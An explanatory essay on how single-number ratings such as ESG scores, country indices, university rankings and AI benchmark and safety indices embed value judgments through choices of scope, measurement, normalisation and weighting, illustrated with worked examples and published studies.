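# How single-number ratings of people and AI models hide value judgments

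## What a single-number rating is and where value judgments enter it

A single-number rating sums up a person, company, country or AI model in one figure, so that others can rank it against its peers. Lenders use credit scores to compare borrowers, and investors use ESG ratings to compare companies' environmental, social and governance records. Several organisations rank countries by "AI readiness", and testing firms rank AI models on an "intelligence index". Most of these ratings are composite scores, which their makers compute from several separate measurements called indicators.

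By 2006, one review had listed more than 160 composite scores that compare countries. In the *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission explain that one number is easier to read than many separate statistics and attracts the press and politicians. They also report the objection of "non-aggregators", who find the weighting arbitrary and would publish only the separate indicators. The OECD and the Commission accept much of this objection, writing that weights "are essentially value judgements" whichever method produces them. A value judgment is a claim about what matters, or how much, that data alone cannot settle.

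### Three kinds of rating

A weight is the multiplier that sets how much an indicator counts, and ratings get their weights in different ways. The makers of most country indices choose the weights themselves, usually equal ones. For a predictive score, a statistician fits the weights so that the score tracks a recorded outcome, such as missed loan payments, as closely as possible. That outcome is called the target variable. An overall grade has no written weights. An admissions committee, for example, looks at the whole case and settles on a number.

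In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), the psychologist Robyn Dawes compared fitted weights, equal weights and an admissions committee's judgment as predictors of how graduate students at the University of Oregon would do. The psychology faculty had rated 111 students from 1 (dropped out in academic difficulty) to 5 (outstanding). Dawes applied both sets of weights to an entrance test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of each student's college. Predictions from the fitted weights had a correlation of .38 with the faculty ratings, when tested on students whose data had not been used in the fitting. Predictions from equal weights had a correlation of .48. The admissions committee's own overall grades had a correlation of .19, but that figure is based on only 23 students because the committee's scale had changed from year to year.

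This is a good result for formulas as predictors, and Dawes cites many more like it. But the formulas predicted another overall grade, faculty impressions, which Dawes used as the target because they largely decide a graduate's first job. He wrote that a department would really like to predict something like "professional self-actualization", but he had no precise definition of it, and nobody could measure it until 20 years after the degree.

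AI testing uses all three kinds. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for testing AI models, with a measure of success such as the percentage of correct answers. When a firm averages several benchmark scores into an index, it chooses the weights. A reward model assigns a single number to an answer. Developers usually fit it to people's choices between pairs of answers, then use its numbers to train another AI model. An LLM judge is a large language model that grades or compares the work of others. Sometimes it is given a rubric, which is a written list of criteria, and sometimes only an instruction to pick the better answer.

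### How a score comes about

The OECD and Commission handbook describes ten steps, several of them statistical checks. For tracing value judgments, a list of eight is more useful:

1. Name the quantity: the makers pick a concept, such as "readiness", and decide what falls under it.
2. Choose the indicators: they decide which parts of the concept count, and whatever they leave out gets a weight of zero.
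3. Measure: they choose the data, and often settle for a proxy, something measurable that stands in for what they are after. The handbook's example is the number of employees who have access to a computer, in place of the number who use one.
4. Normalise: nobody can add dollars to years, so the makers choose a common scale and with it what counts as the bottom and the top. A common method subtracts the lowest value and divides by the range.
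5. Weight: they decide how much each indicator counts.
6. Combine: they choose an aggregation rule, usually an average. The European Commission's *Your 10-Step Pocket Guide to Composite Indicators & Scoreboards* tells them to consider here whether a surplus on one indicator may make up for a deficit on another.
7. Set a cut-off: someone picks the score at which a decision changes, say from refusal to approval, and so decides how many wrong refusals are worth one wrong approval.
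8. Publish: the makers decide what goes out beside the number, which may be the full set of indicators, a margin of uncertainty or nothing.

When the makers of a rating fit its weights to data, they no longer choose the weights themselves, but their choice of target variable matters more. *Problem Formulation and Fairness* (2019) gives the example of an employer looking for good sales staff. Whether someone is personable is hard to specify or measure, so the employer may define a good employee as the one with the highest predicted sales, which turns hiring into a sales-forecasting problem. One target variable can produce a model that disadvantages a legally protected group where another would not.

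Decancq and Lugo (2008), in *Setting weights in multidimensional indices of well-being and deprivation*, use two invented people to show that the choice of how to normalise, weight and combine figures can change who ranks higher. Ann has an income of $1,000 and a life expectancy of 90 years. Bob has $2,000 and 50 years. If each figure is divided by the median in their society ($2,500 and 80 years) and the results are averaged with equal weights, Ann leads by 0.76 to 0.71. If the weight on income rises to three quarters, Bob leads. He also leads with equal weights if everyone else becomes poorer and sicker, so that the medians fall to $1,000 and 60 years, even though nothing about Ann or Bob has changed. Replacing the plain average with one that penalises uneven results puts Bob ahead too.

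Rankings based on real data can depend just as much on the choice of weights. Decancq and Lugo cite a 1987 analysis by Becker and colleagues of the quality of life in 329 US metropolitan areas. With suitable weights, 134 of the areas could come first and 150 could come last. These counts include 59 areas that could come either first or last.

### Two models and one weight

Suppose a tester gives two AI models a coding test and an honesty test, each with a top score of 100.

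| | Coding | Honesty | Average with equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 60 | 70 |
| Model B | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |

Model A wins. Now let coding have the weight *w*, which leaves 1 − *w* for honesty:

A = 80*w* + 60(1 − *w*) = 60 + 20*w*

B = 60*w* + 75(1 − *w*) = 75 − 15*w*

A leads only when 60 + 20*w* is greater than 75 − 15*w*, that is, when *w* is above 3/7 (about 0.43). At a weight of 0.4, B leads on the same test results.

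The weight sets a trade-off rate, the amount of one indicator that offsets the loss of one unit of another. With equal weights, one point of honesty offsets one point of coding. When coding has a weight of 3/7, B's 15 extra points of honesty exactly offset A's 20 extra points of coding. Anyone who calls A the better model is therefore judging that its extra coding points are worth more than B's extra honesty points.

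More testing can move the crossover. If a longer honesty test raised A's result from 60 to 62, A would lead at weights above about 0.39. But testing the models can't show which side of the crossover the weight should be on, because the weight is not a property of either model. A firm that wants a tool for throwaway scripts and a clinic that wants one for patient letters could agree on every figure in the table and still rank the two models differently.

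Dawes found that formulas with quite different weights give similar predictions. For example, if two indicators X and Y are uncorrelated, the scores X + 2Y and 2X + Y still correlate at .80. This supports using simple scores, but the finding concerns only the broad order of a large group and fails when indicators are negatively correlated. It also comes from prediction, where scores can be checked against a later outcome. Decancq and Lugo show that an individual's own score is insensitive to the weights when their normalised results are similar on every indicator. Models A and B are each stronger on a different indicator, so their order depends on the weight.

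### Empirical claims, value judgments and mixed claims

It is an empirical claim that model A solved 80 of 100 coding tasks, since someone can rerun the tasks and find it wrong, but treating coding as equal in importance to honesty is a value judgment.

Public disputes often mix questions of fact with value judgments. Dawes recounts a case from Denver, where in 1974 the police wanted to replace their round-nosed bullets with hollow-point ones. Civil liberties and minority groups objected that the new bullets would cause worse injuries. Both sides brought in ballistics experts and argued for or against particular bullets. Two researchers, Hammond and Adelman, instead asked the policymakers what a bullet should do. The policymakers gave three criteria: stop an attacker from firing back, avoid serious injury and avoid harm to bystanders. Ballistics experts then rated each bullet on each criterion.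 The policymakers could not agree on weights, so Hammond and Adelman proposed equal ones, and the city council accepted the bullet that scored highest.

That bullet beat the one then in use on all three criteria. An option dominates another when it is at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one, and we can then prefer it without weighting the criteria. But choosing that bullet from the eight that no other bullet dominated did require weights.

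Some claims cannot be cleanly separated into facts and value judgments. The philosopher Anna Alexandrova, in *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, calls them mixed claims. A mixed claim is an empirical claim about a cause or a correlation in which the definition of at least one term presupposes a moral, prudential, political or aesthetic judgment. (Prudential values concern what is good for the person in question.) "Long commutes are associated with lower well-being" is one example. Surveys can support or undermine it, but researchers must first decide whether well-being is pleasant feeling, satisfaction with life or good functioning. That decision can change the finding. Alexandrova cites work by Kahneman and Deaton, who found that high income improves people's evaluation of their lives but not their emotional well-being.

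All science involves some judgment. As Alexandrova argues in *Value-Added Science*, facts alone don't determine which theory to accept, so the choice also depends on something else, such as a view about which theory is simplest. In a mixed claim, the judgment is part of the meaning of the thing measured.

Ernest Nagel, a philosopher of science, proposed in 1961 to keep such judgments out by having researchers state the disputed definition as a condition, as in "if well-being is good functioning over a lifetime, then happiness can impede it." Ratings can be handled the same way, since "if coding's weight is above 3/7, model A ranks first" is an empirical claim. Alexandrova objects that somebody must still choose which conditions to study, and that such choices recur even in the details of a protocol. She adds that a strict division of labour discards what researchers learn about values from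 facts. Developmental psychologists, for example, hold that attachment is crucial to a child's well-being because they have seen how institutions harm orphans.

Nagel's approach works for two models and one weight because one sentence covers every case. With a dozen indicators and several ways to scale them, there would be too many conditionals to print. Rankings are usually published without any "if" clause.

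Rating countries on their readiness for epidemics shows the difficulty. In October 2019 the Global Health Security Index ranked 195 countries on preparedness, using 140 questions in six categories. The United States came first and the United Kingdom second. Kaiser, Chen and Gluckman (2020), in *Should policy makers trust composite indices?*, compared the ranking with Covid-19 deaths per million people up to June 2020. Both countries were among the worst hit, while Jamaica (147th) and Fiji (168th) had virtually eliminated the disease. Only 20 of 178 countries ranked within 20 places of their index position when ordered by deaths. The comparison is early and relies on uneven national counts, and a well-equipped government may still make bad decisions. But it exposes a question that the word "preparedness" hid. Kaiser and colleagues ask whether wide public compliance and good communication can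 make up for fewer intensive care places. The answer depends partly on epidemiology and partly on a view about what a country owes its sick and what it may demand of the healthy.

Lenders make a value judgment about creditworthiness when they choose a credit score's target variable. A lender who fits the score to missed payments takes "creditworthy" to mean "likely to pay on time", but it could also mean "profitable to lend to" or "able to carry the debt without hardship". Someone who skips meals to make every payment is creditworthy by the first definition but not by the third. Lenders can check the empirical claim that people with higher scores miss fewer payments, but the claim that these people are more creditworthy is mixed, because it also depends on a value judgment about what "creditworthy" should mean.

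*Making Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li, 2022) calls "intelligence" a thick concept, meaning that it both describes abilities and praises them. Some psychologists have tried to replace it with a purely statistical quantity, Spearman's *g*, the factor common to people's results across many mental tests. By current estimates, *g* accounts for at most about half of the variation in IQ scores, so the boundaries of the narrower abilities remain unsettled. Researchers also defend IQ tests by showing that they predict outcomes "that people deem important", which again relies on a value judgment. Blili-Hamelin and Hancox-Li argue that the makers of AI benchmarks must make value judgments too, because they decide which tasks matter enough to include.

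### Four ways a judgment can be hidden

These value judgments don't make ratings illegitimate. The handbook says there is no "objective" way to set weights but still defends composite scores, provided the whole process is transparent. Alexandrova likewise wants to keep mixed claims in science. She worries about researchers imposing values that the people they study have good reason to reject, or failing to notice that they have made a value judgment at all. As an example of the second problem, she quotes a British Treasury economist who said, "Cost-benefit analysis is what evaluation means!"

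A company can hide the value judgments in a rating simply by keeping its formula secret, and there is little public information about how the main US credit scores perform. Judgments can also be hidden when a rating's components are public. Alexandrova points to indices of child well-being that combine infant mortality, vaccination, school attendance and a few other statistics. The researchers claim only that these statistics indicate child well-being, and they usually leave open what it is. Detail is also lost as an index is passed on, and Kaiser and colleagues observe that the values in it become less visible the closer it gets to the decision-maker.

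Other judgments are visible but look neutral, and the standard example is equal weights. Makers often choose them because they have no basis for choosing others, but as Decancq and Lugo point out, equal weights imply particular trade-offs just as any other weights do. In the example of the two models, they determine the winner. Equal weights can also have unequal effects. If one heading has six indicators and another has two, weighting the indicators equally gives the first heading three times the weight of the second. Overlap between criteria has a similar effect. In Denver, the ratings for serious injury and for harm to bystanders were almost perfectly correlated, so equal weights on three criteria gave about two thirds of the total to what was nearly a single measurement. Whether this is double counting depends on whether one regards an injured suspect and an injured bystander as separate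 harms, a question that can't be answered from the correlation.

In other scores, the makers disclose an indicator's weight, but that weight differs from the indicator's actual influence on the ranking, which also depends on how much the results vary.

Some raters cannot state the value judgments behind their ratings even when asked. A committee member or an LLM judge that gives an overall verdict has no list of weights to report. Researchers can fit a formula to a judge's past verdicts, as Dawes and others did, but the resulting weights only simulate the judge, because the judge did not use them to reach those verdicts.

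## Choosing what counts and how to measure it: ratings of companies

ESG ratings cover things like a company's carbon emissions, its treatment of workers and the independence of its board. The first ESG rating agency, Vigeo Eiris, opened in France in 1983, according to *Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2020). The market was small then, and its customers included faith-based organisations, but it has since grown enormously. According to the preamble of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/3005* (2024), more than 5,300 institutions with over €120 trillion under management have signed the UN-supported Principles for Responsible Investment, which commit them to using ESG information.

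Raters disagree about what a good rating should mean. Some think it should show investors how much environmental and social problems threaten the company's profits. Others think it should also cover what the company does to the environment and society. EU law calls the combination "double materiality" and lets a rater assess either part or both.

A company can score well on risk to investors and badly on its effect on the world, or the other way around. Suppose a company bottles groundwater in a dry valley. It has a cheap thirty-year permit, no lawsuits and a careful board, but neighboring farmers' wells are running dry. A rater who looks at risk to investors might give it 85 out of 100, because the permit protects its profits. A rater who looks at its effect on the valley might give it 20. A ski resort with low emissions and contented staff could get 25 for risk, because the snow is disappearing,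 and 80 for impact. If a rater averages the two scores, both companies get 52.5.

Creditworthiness has a fairly clear definition, the probability that a borrower defaults, and different agencies' credit ratings correlate at about 0.99. By contrast, Berg and colleagues describe ESG performance as "a concept based on values that are diverse and evolving", so ESG raters are partly selling an interpretation of the term.

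### Six ratings of the same companies

To find out how much raters disagree and why, Berg and colleagues compared six providers' 2014 ratings of the same 924 companies, along with the indicators behind them. The providers were KLD, Sustainalytics, Vigeo Eiris, RobecoSAM, Asset4 and MSCI. Correlations between pairs of providers' ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54. Only 15 companies, out of a possible 184, were in the top fifth of all six ratings. The raters broadly agreed on a high rating for Heineken and a middling one for Apple, but their ratings of Intel, AT&T and Philip Morris differed widely.

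Two raters can differ because they cover different issues (scope), use different indicators for the same issue (measurement), or weight the issues differently. The six raters used 709 indicators in total, from 38 at Vigeo Eiris to 282 at Asset4. To separate the causes of disagreement, Berg and colleagues sorted the indicators into 65 categories. They created a category whenever indicators from two raters described the same attribute, and set aside indicators that only one rater used. All six raters covered ten of the categories, including water, supply chains, and health and safety. Only two covered lobbying, and some left out taxes.

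Berg and colleagues then averaged each rater's indicators within a category to get a category score. For each rater, they looked for the weights that best reproduced its overall ratings from its category scores:

rating = *w*₁ × (category 1) + *w*₂ × (category 2) + … + error

They allowed no negative weights. Where a rater had no data on a company in some category, they entered a zero, which treats missing data as poor performance. This simple formula accounted for 79% of the variation in MSCI's ratings and for 90% to 99% in the other five. (KLD's 99% is less impressive than it looks. KLD publishes only lists of strengths and weaknesses, so Berg and colleagues had made its overall rating themselves by simple addition and subtraction.)

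With a formula for each rater, they could split the gap between any two ratings of a company into three parts:

- **Scope:** the part that comes from categories only one of the two raters covers.
- **Measurement:** the part that comes from different scores in the categories they share, with the same weights applied to both raters.
- **Weights:** the remainder, which arises because the raters weight the shared categories differently.

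Asset4 rated Barrick Gold, a mining company, 0.52 standard deviations above the average company, while KLD rated it 1.10 below. Of the re-estimated gap of 1.60, differences in scope account for 0.41, measurement for 0.77 and weights for 0.42. Asset4 considered Barrick's resource efficiency and board, which raised its rating, and its taxes, which lowered it. KLD considered none of the three. The two raters also scored Barrick's remuneration practices so differently that this category accounts for about a third of the whole gap.

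In the final version of their study, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) attribute 56% of the overall disagreement to measurement, 38% to scope and 6% to weights. The shares depend on the sample and method. An earlier version with five raters, summarised in MIT Sloan's *Why ESG ratings vary so widely*, also put measurement first, at 50.1%, followed by scope at 36.7% and weights at 13.2%.

### The rater effect

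Some of the disagreement over measurement follows a pattern that Berg and colleagues call the rater effect. A rater that gave a company a high score in one category tended to give it high scores in the others too.

A well-run company may deserve high scores in every category, but then all the raters should give it high scores. Berg and colleagues therefore first accounted for differences between companies that showed up across all six raters. These explained 22% of the variation in category scores. Adding each rater's own general view of each company explained a further 16 percentage points, or 15 if the calculation also included each company's strengths and weaknesses by category.

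They suggest two possible causes. The first is that agencies mostly assign analysts to companies rather than to issues, so one analyst's impression of a company can influence every score it gets. LLM judges show a similar spill-over between criteria. The second, which came up in discussions with RobecoSAM, is that some raters will not give a company a good score on an indicator, however well it performs, unless it has answered the matching question in their questionnaire. A company that fills in questionnaires diligently then gains in many categories.

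This is a problem for anyone who uses the component scores instead of the overall rating. An investor who cares only about human rights can buy the human rights score separately, but that score will partly reflect the rater's opinion of the company in other areas. Berg and colleagues point out that averaging several raters' scores may not remove this distortion, because it is not random.

### Whether the 6% makes values unimportant

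There is some support for the view that raters mostly disagree about facts and that their values hardly matter. Weights explain only 6% of the disagreement. When Berg and colleagues recalculated the ratings with the same categories and weights for every rater, the average correlation rose only from 0.54 to 0.63, after an adjustment for the narrower spread of the new ratings. Raters who shared a definition of ESG would still disagree a good deal.

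But the 6% covers only the weights on categories that both raters include. As Berg and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote, omitting a category in effect gives it a weight of zero. If scope counts as weighting, the share rises to 44%. Not all of that reflects values, since a rater may leave out taxes because the figures are hard to get. Still, a rater who thought tax avoidance was among the worst things a company could do would presumably try harder to get them.

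Choosing an indicator can also be a value judgment. A rater can measure gender equality by counting the women on a company's board or by comparing what its male and female employees earn. Counting directors prioritizes who holds power at the top, while comparing pay gives more attention to ordinary employees. A company can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

Raters also have to choose between measuring a company's policies and measuring its conduct. Suppose company P has a detailed policy against harassment, a hotline and 12 upheld complaints per 1,000 employees, while company Q has no policy and three upheld complaints per 1,000. Which company rates higher depends on whether the rater counts policies or complaints. That choice is partly factual, because a policy might predict better conduct in future, and Q's employees might be too frightened to complain. But the rater also has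 to decide how much credit a company deserves for trying, which is a value judgment that data about P and Q can't settle.

Raters rely heavily on companies' own accounts of their policies and activities. The OECD's *Behind ESG ratings* classified over 2,000 metrics from eight major rating products. According to a summary by the asset manager Mirova, 68% of them capture self-reported policies and activities, while 30% measure outcomes. The number of metrics for greenhouse gas emissions ranged from 1 in one product to 47 in another. In *The limitations of ESG data* (2025), the campaign group Electronics Watch says that more than 80% of labour and human rights metrics come from the companies themselves, and objects that workers in the supply chain have no say in them.

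Some disagreement over measurement is probably due to error. Whether a company's chief executive also chairs its board is a matter of public record, yet the raters' scores on this point correlated at only 0.59. The correlation was 0.30 for health and safety and 0.04 for taxes. Berg and colleagues' method cannot distinguish a mistake from a deliberate choice of indicator, because either one makes scores in the same category differ. It is therefore unknown how much of the 56% reflects values.

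The three percentages also miss any value judgment that all six raters share, because they measure only disagreement. All six raters had an estimated weight of zero for a few categories, including environmental fines and ozone-depleting gases. Those categories add nothing to the 56%, the 38% or the 6%, although a person who cared about the ozone layer would object to all six ratings. If all six raters started taking companies' word for how they treat workers, their ratings might well agree more closely, and the value judgment would be harder to notice.

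Weights account for a small share of the total disagreement, but their effect on a particular company's rating is not always small. In the 2020 version of the study, differences in weights moved a company's rating by 0.34 standard deviations on average, compared with 0.54 for measurement and 0.48 for scope. These three shifts often partly cancel out, but for Barrick Gold they all went in the same direction, and weights made up about a quarter of the gap between its ratings.

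### Different ratings for different investors

Berg and colleagues see some of this disagreement as acceptable, because investors want different things and may be better off with a choice of ratings that differ in scope and weights. An investor who cares most about child labour, for example, should be able to find or build a rating that gives it a high weight.

Azarmsa and Shapiro, in *The Market for ESG Ratings* (2026), give an economic argument for the same view. In their model, two raters assess companies in two categories, such as environmental and social. If each specialises in one category, their ratings disagree the most, but investors also learn the most because neither rater duplicates the other's work. Competition can prevent this specialisation. An investor who will buy shares only after good news in both categories has little use for a rating that covers one, so both raters may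 spread their effort over both and produce less information in total. Azarmsa and Shapiro conclude that regulators should not try to reduce disagreement for its own sake, though they accept that some of it is just noise.

*Fund Competition under Conflicting ESG Rating Methodologies* presents another 2026 model, in which investors prefer different rating methods. Moving towards one common method changes how well funds match the investors who buy them, so convergence is not simply an improvement in this model either.

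This defence works for investors who know what their rater counts. Two investors with the same aims gain nothing from getting different answers because they use different raters, and Berg and colleagues argue that ratings for the same investor should not differ in scope or weights. The defence also leaves out people who don't buy ratings. The farmers in the dry valley may have more at stake than the bottling company's shareholders, but raters have little commercial reason to design a rating around what farmers want.

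### What EU law now requires

The EU has opted for disclosure and has left the methods to the raters. Its regulation has applied since 2 July 2026. ESMA, on its page *ESG Rating Providers*, explains that it supervises the raters directly and that medium and large ones already in business had until 2 November 2026 to apply for authorisation. (ESMA is the EU's securities markets authority.) Under the European Union rules, a rater must tell the public, among other things:

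- whether a rating assesses risks to the company, the company's impacts or both, and if both, in what proportion
- which topics the rating covers under each of the three headings
- what limitations its data and methods have
- whether it uses AI to collect data or produce ratings, and the risks of doing so.

The rater must also publish separate environmental, social and governance ratings. It may combine them into one ESG rating if it discloses the weight of each and explains how it set the weights. Subscribers and rated companies get more detail, including the main indicators under each heading. Raters must state that their ratings are their own opinion. They do not have to reveal trade secrets.

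A more detailed EU regulation on disclosure came into force on 17 August 2026, according to the law firm Linklaters. The UK's financial regulator published its own final rules in November, and raters there will need authorisation from 29 June 2028, Professional Adviser reported in *FCA brings ESG ratings providers under scope for first time* (2026).

The requirement to distinguish risk from impact would immediately help a reader of the bottling company's rating. Separate ratings for the three headings help less than one might expect, because each is still a composite score and the six raters in the study agreed no more on these than on the overall rating. The average correlation between raters was 0.53 for environmental ratings, 0.42 for social ones and 0.30 for governance, compared with 0.54 overall. The public also sees the topics but not necessarily the indicators, so it may not learn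 whether a rater measured a company's policies or its record.

It is too early to tell whether the regulation will bring ratings closer. Berg (2025), in a later article also called *Aggregate Confusion*, expects the divergence to persist because ESG ratings have no single measurable outcome to check them against. Other work from 2025 and 2026 gives no sign of convergence, though much of it relies on older figures. *ESG Ratings Disagreement and Trading Behaviour* (2025) cites an average correlation of 0.46 and research showing that disagreement had grown over time. *Same Firms, Different Verdicts* (2026) notes that correlations often fall below 0.60. *ESG Rating Divergence and their Predictive Power for Carbon Emissions*, a study of 478 large European companies, found significant divergence and no statistically significant tendency for better-rated companies to emit less carbon later.

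Some researchers hope that AI can improve these ratings. *The Price of Greenwashing* (2026) proposes using machine learning to verify companies' climate claims, focusing on the gap between a company's reported and true emissions. A reliable tool would reduce measurement error on one important indicator, but people would still have to decide how much emissions should count relative to wages or safety at work.

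### Grading the developers of AI

The same questions of scope and measurement arise when the companies are AI developers. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI and other technologies, grades them on safety about twice a year. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) came out in July and covers nine companies. It has 37 indicators in six domains. These are the grades of six of the companies:

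| Domain (number of indicators) | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Z.ai | Alibaba Cloud | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (6) | C+ | C+ | D+ | F | F | D- |
| Current harms (9) | B- | C | D- | C- | C- | F |
| Safety frameworks (4) | B- | C+ | C- | D- | D- | D |
| Existential safety (4) | D+ | D+ | F | F | F | F |
| Governance and accountability (4) | B | C | D+ | F | D- | F |
| Information sharing (10) | B+ | B- | D+ | D | D | D |
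| **Overall score (out of 4.3)** | 2.66 | 2.28 | 1.32 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.65 |

FLI's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June 2026 from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts on AI and its governance then gave each company a letter grade in the domains they knew about. FLI set grading scales but did not weight the indicators within a domain, so that the reviewers could emphasise whatever they thought most critical. FLI turned the letters into numbers, averaged the reviewers' grades in each domain and then averaged the six domains.

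The index calculates each overall grade as an equally weighted average of the domain grades, so existential safety, with four indicators, counts as much as information sharing, with ten. If a reviewer weighted every indicator within a domain equally, each existential safety indicator would count two and a half times as much as each information sharing indicator.

Anthropic's first place depends very little on the weights, because it leads in five domains and trails OpenAI only in risk assessment. Weights matter more further down the ranking. Meta ranks above Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud overall, but both Chinese companies beat it on current harms, so a user who cared mainly about that domain would rank both above Meta. The letter grades can also mislead, because each covers a range of scores. Alibaba Cloud's grades are at least as good as Z.ai's in every domain and better in governance, so it would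 seem to rank higher under any weights, but Z.ai has the higher overall score, by 0.88 to 0.87.

FLI's choice of scope reflects its concerns. One whole domain, existential safety, covers how well a company is prepared for extreme risks from future AI that could match or exceed human abilities. FLI notes that leading governance frameworks do not explicitly address this and argues that planning is urgently needed. One indicator under information sharing is whether the company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it would be safe and controllable. A company can share information freely and still oppose such a ban. Another indicator is whether the company answered FLI's own survey, as five of the nine did. This survey resembles the questionnaires behind the rater effect.

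The 2026 edition also added an indicator for military use of AI, and some companies dispute the case against them. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's "questionable military engagements". FLI reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was asked about a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children, he said he did not know how the company's system had been used. He maintained that the use did not violate the company's red lines because a human had made the final decision. Alibaba Cloud and Z.ai deny American allegations that they have military ties. Evidence could in principle settle whether those ties exist, but Amodei's argument depends on what a developer is answerable for, which is partly a value judgment.

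The index has much the same measurement problem as ESG ratings. Grades in the safety frameworks domain are based on published documents. The risk assessment domain is meant to cover tests that companies have actually run, but the evidence still comes largely from their own reports. FLI says that it cannot independently verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful. It also concedes that a rater who relies on public information cannot easily distinguish poor safety practices from poor disclosure. A secretive company with excellent internal controls would get bad grades. Whether it should get them depends partly on whether one thinks that a developer of powerful AI owes the public an account of its precautions.

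The current harms domain relies mainly on benchmark results, along with records of safety incidents and checks on issues such as user privacy. One reviewer called it "not a fully representative assessment of current harm". FLI agrees that the domain probably understates the problem, because it leaves out or barely captures harms that are hard to count, such as effects on education and the concentration of power.

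FLI publishes the evidence it gave the reviewers, so readers can use it to grade the companies themselves. But it keeps the reviewers' individual grades confidential, so readers can't tell whether a C means that all the reviewers gave a C or that some gave an A and others an F. They also can't test the grades for a rater effect.

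## Scaling, weighting and adding: development and AI readiness indices

The Human Development Index (HDI) rates countries on life expectancy, education and income. The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has published it since 1990 as an alternative to judging countries by income alone. Paruolo, Saisana and Saltelli (2011) point out in *Ratings and rankings* that choosing those three things and treating them as equally important are both value judgments. UNDP publishes its weights, but their effect is harder to see because it also depends on how UNDP scales and combines the three measurements.

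### Three formulas

Most makers of country indices start with min-max normalisation, which puts every indicator on a scale from 0 to 1:

*x* = (*X* − lowest) / (highest − lowest)

*X* is the country's raw figure, and "lowest" and "highest" are the end points that the makers have picked for the scale. They then usually take a weighted mean, with weights that add up to 1:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₖ*x*ₖ

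A geometric mean multiplies the indicators instead of adding them, and uses the weights as powers:

score = *x*₁^*w*₁ × *x*₂^*w*₂ × … × *x*ₖ^*w*ₖ

In a weighted mean, one more unit of *x*₁ adds *w*₁ to the score and one unit less of *x*₂ takes away *w*₂. One unit of the first indicator therefore offsets *w*₁/*w*₂ units of the second, and this ratio is the trade-off rate. But these are units of the normalised scale. In raw units such as years or dollars, the trade-off rate also depends on the end points:

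trade-off rate in raw units = (*w*₁/*w*₂) × (range of indicator 2 / range of indicator 1)

Suppose an index has two indicators with equal weights, the percentage of households online and the average years of schooling. The first runs from 0 to 100. If schooling runs from 0 to 20 years, a year of schooling is worth a twentieth of its scale, which offsets 5 percentage points of households online. If the makers decide that schooling should run from 5 to 15 years, a year is worth a tenth of the scale and offsets 10 points. That is enough to change which of two invented countries ranks higher:

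| | Households online | Years of schooling | Score with schooling from 0 to 20 | Score with schooling from 5 to 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country C | 80% | 8 | 0.600 | 0.550 |
| Country D | 62% | 11 | 0.585 | 0.610 |

The makers would publish weights of 50% each in both cases. Neither scale is a mistake, since the first might run from no schooling to a full education and the second from the lowest figure in the data to the highest, which is a common choice. With the second method, adding or removing a country with an extreme figure changes the trade-off rate for every country in the index.

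Some makers standardise instead, subtracting the average and dividing by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the countries' figures are spread. This gives all indicators the same spread, but Paruolo and colleagues note that it makes scores harder to compare over time, because the average and the spread change from one edition to the next. Those changes also alter the trade-off rates in raw units.

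### Stated weight and effective influence

Even with a fixed scale, readers can't tell from an indicator's stated weight how strongly it moves the final score. Paruolo and colleagues give the example of a university dean who scores her staff on publications, teaching and administrative work. She wants the three to matter equally, so she standardises them and gives each a weight of one third. Publications are uncorrelated with the other two, but teaching and administration correlate at 0.7.

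Dividing by three does not affect correlations, so it is easiest to work with the sum of the three indicators. Each has a variance (the square of the standard deviation) of 1. The variance of the sum is 3, plus 2 × 0.7 for the correlated pair, which makes 4.4. The covariance of publications with the sum is 1, while for teaching it is 1 + 0.7 = 1.7, because teaching brings some of administration along with it. The squared correlation of each indicator with the total is its squared covariance divided by 4.4:

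- publications: 1² / 4.4 = 0.227
- teaching: 1.7² / 4.4 = 0.657
- administration: 1.7² / 4.4 = 0.657

Publications have about a third as much influence as either of the other two measures. A researcher on the dean's staff could complain with some justification that research hardly counts, and the dean could reply that the formula weights all three equally.

Differences in variance have a similar effect. In a second version of the example, the indicators are uncorrelated, but publications have a variance of 7 and the other two have a variance of 1. The squared correlations are 7/9 for publications and 1/9 for each of the others. (Paruolo and colleagues mistakenly print 1/63 for the smaller figure.) Min-max normalisation does not remove such differences, because two indicators that both run from 0 to 1 can still have very different variances.

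Paruolo and colleagues then measured effective influence in six published ratings. For each indicator, they estimated how much the variance of the total would fall, on average, if that indicator were fixed. The table shows their estimates, rescaled to sum to 100% for each rating, for the 2009 HDI, which had four indicators, and the 2008 university ranking of the *Times Higher Education Supplement* (THES).

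| Rating | Indicator | Stated weight | Share of effective influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| HDI 2009 | Life expectancy | 33% | 25% |
| | Adult literacy | 22% | 24% |
| | Enrolment in education | 11% | 25% |
| | Income (GDP per head) | 33% | 26% |
| THES 2008 | Academics' opinions | 40% | 36% |
| | Employers' opinions | 10% | 24% |
| | Ratio of teachers to students | 20% | 9% |
| | Citations per member of staff | 20% | 17% |
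| | International staff | 5% | 5% |
| | International students | 5% | 7% |

In the HDI, enrolment had a third of the weight of life expectancy but about the same influence. The four indicators were so strongly correlated, at 0.74 on average, that each ranked the 142 countries in roughly the same order. Paruolo and colleagues call the weights in such cases "little more than cosmetic". The mismatch mattered more in the THES ranking, which gave half the weight to opinion surveys that had about 60% of the influence. Its only indicator of teaching had less than half the influence its weight suggested. The rival Shanghai ranking came closer to its stated weights. Its indicators had weights of 10% or 20% and shares of influence between 14% and 19%.

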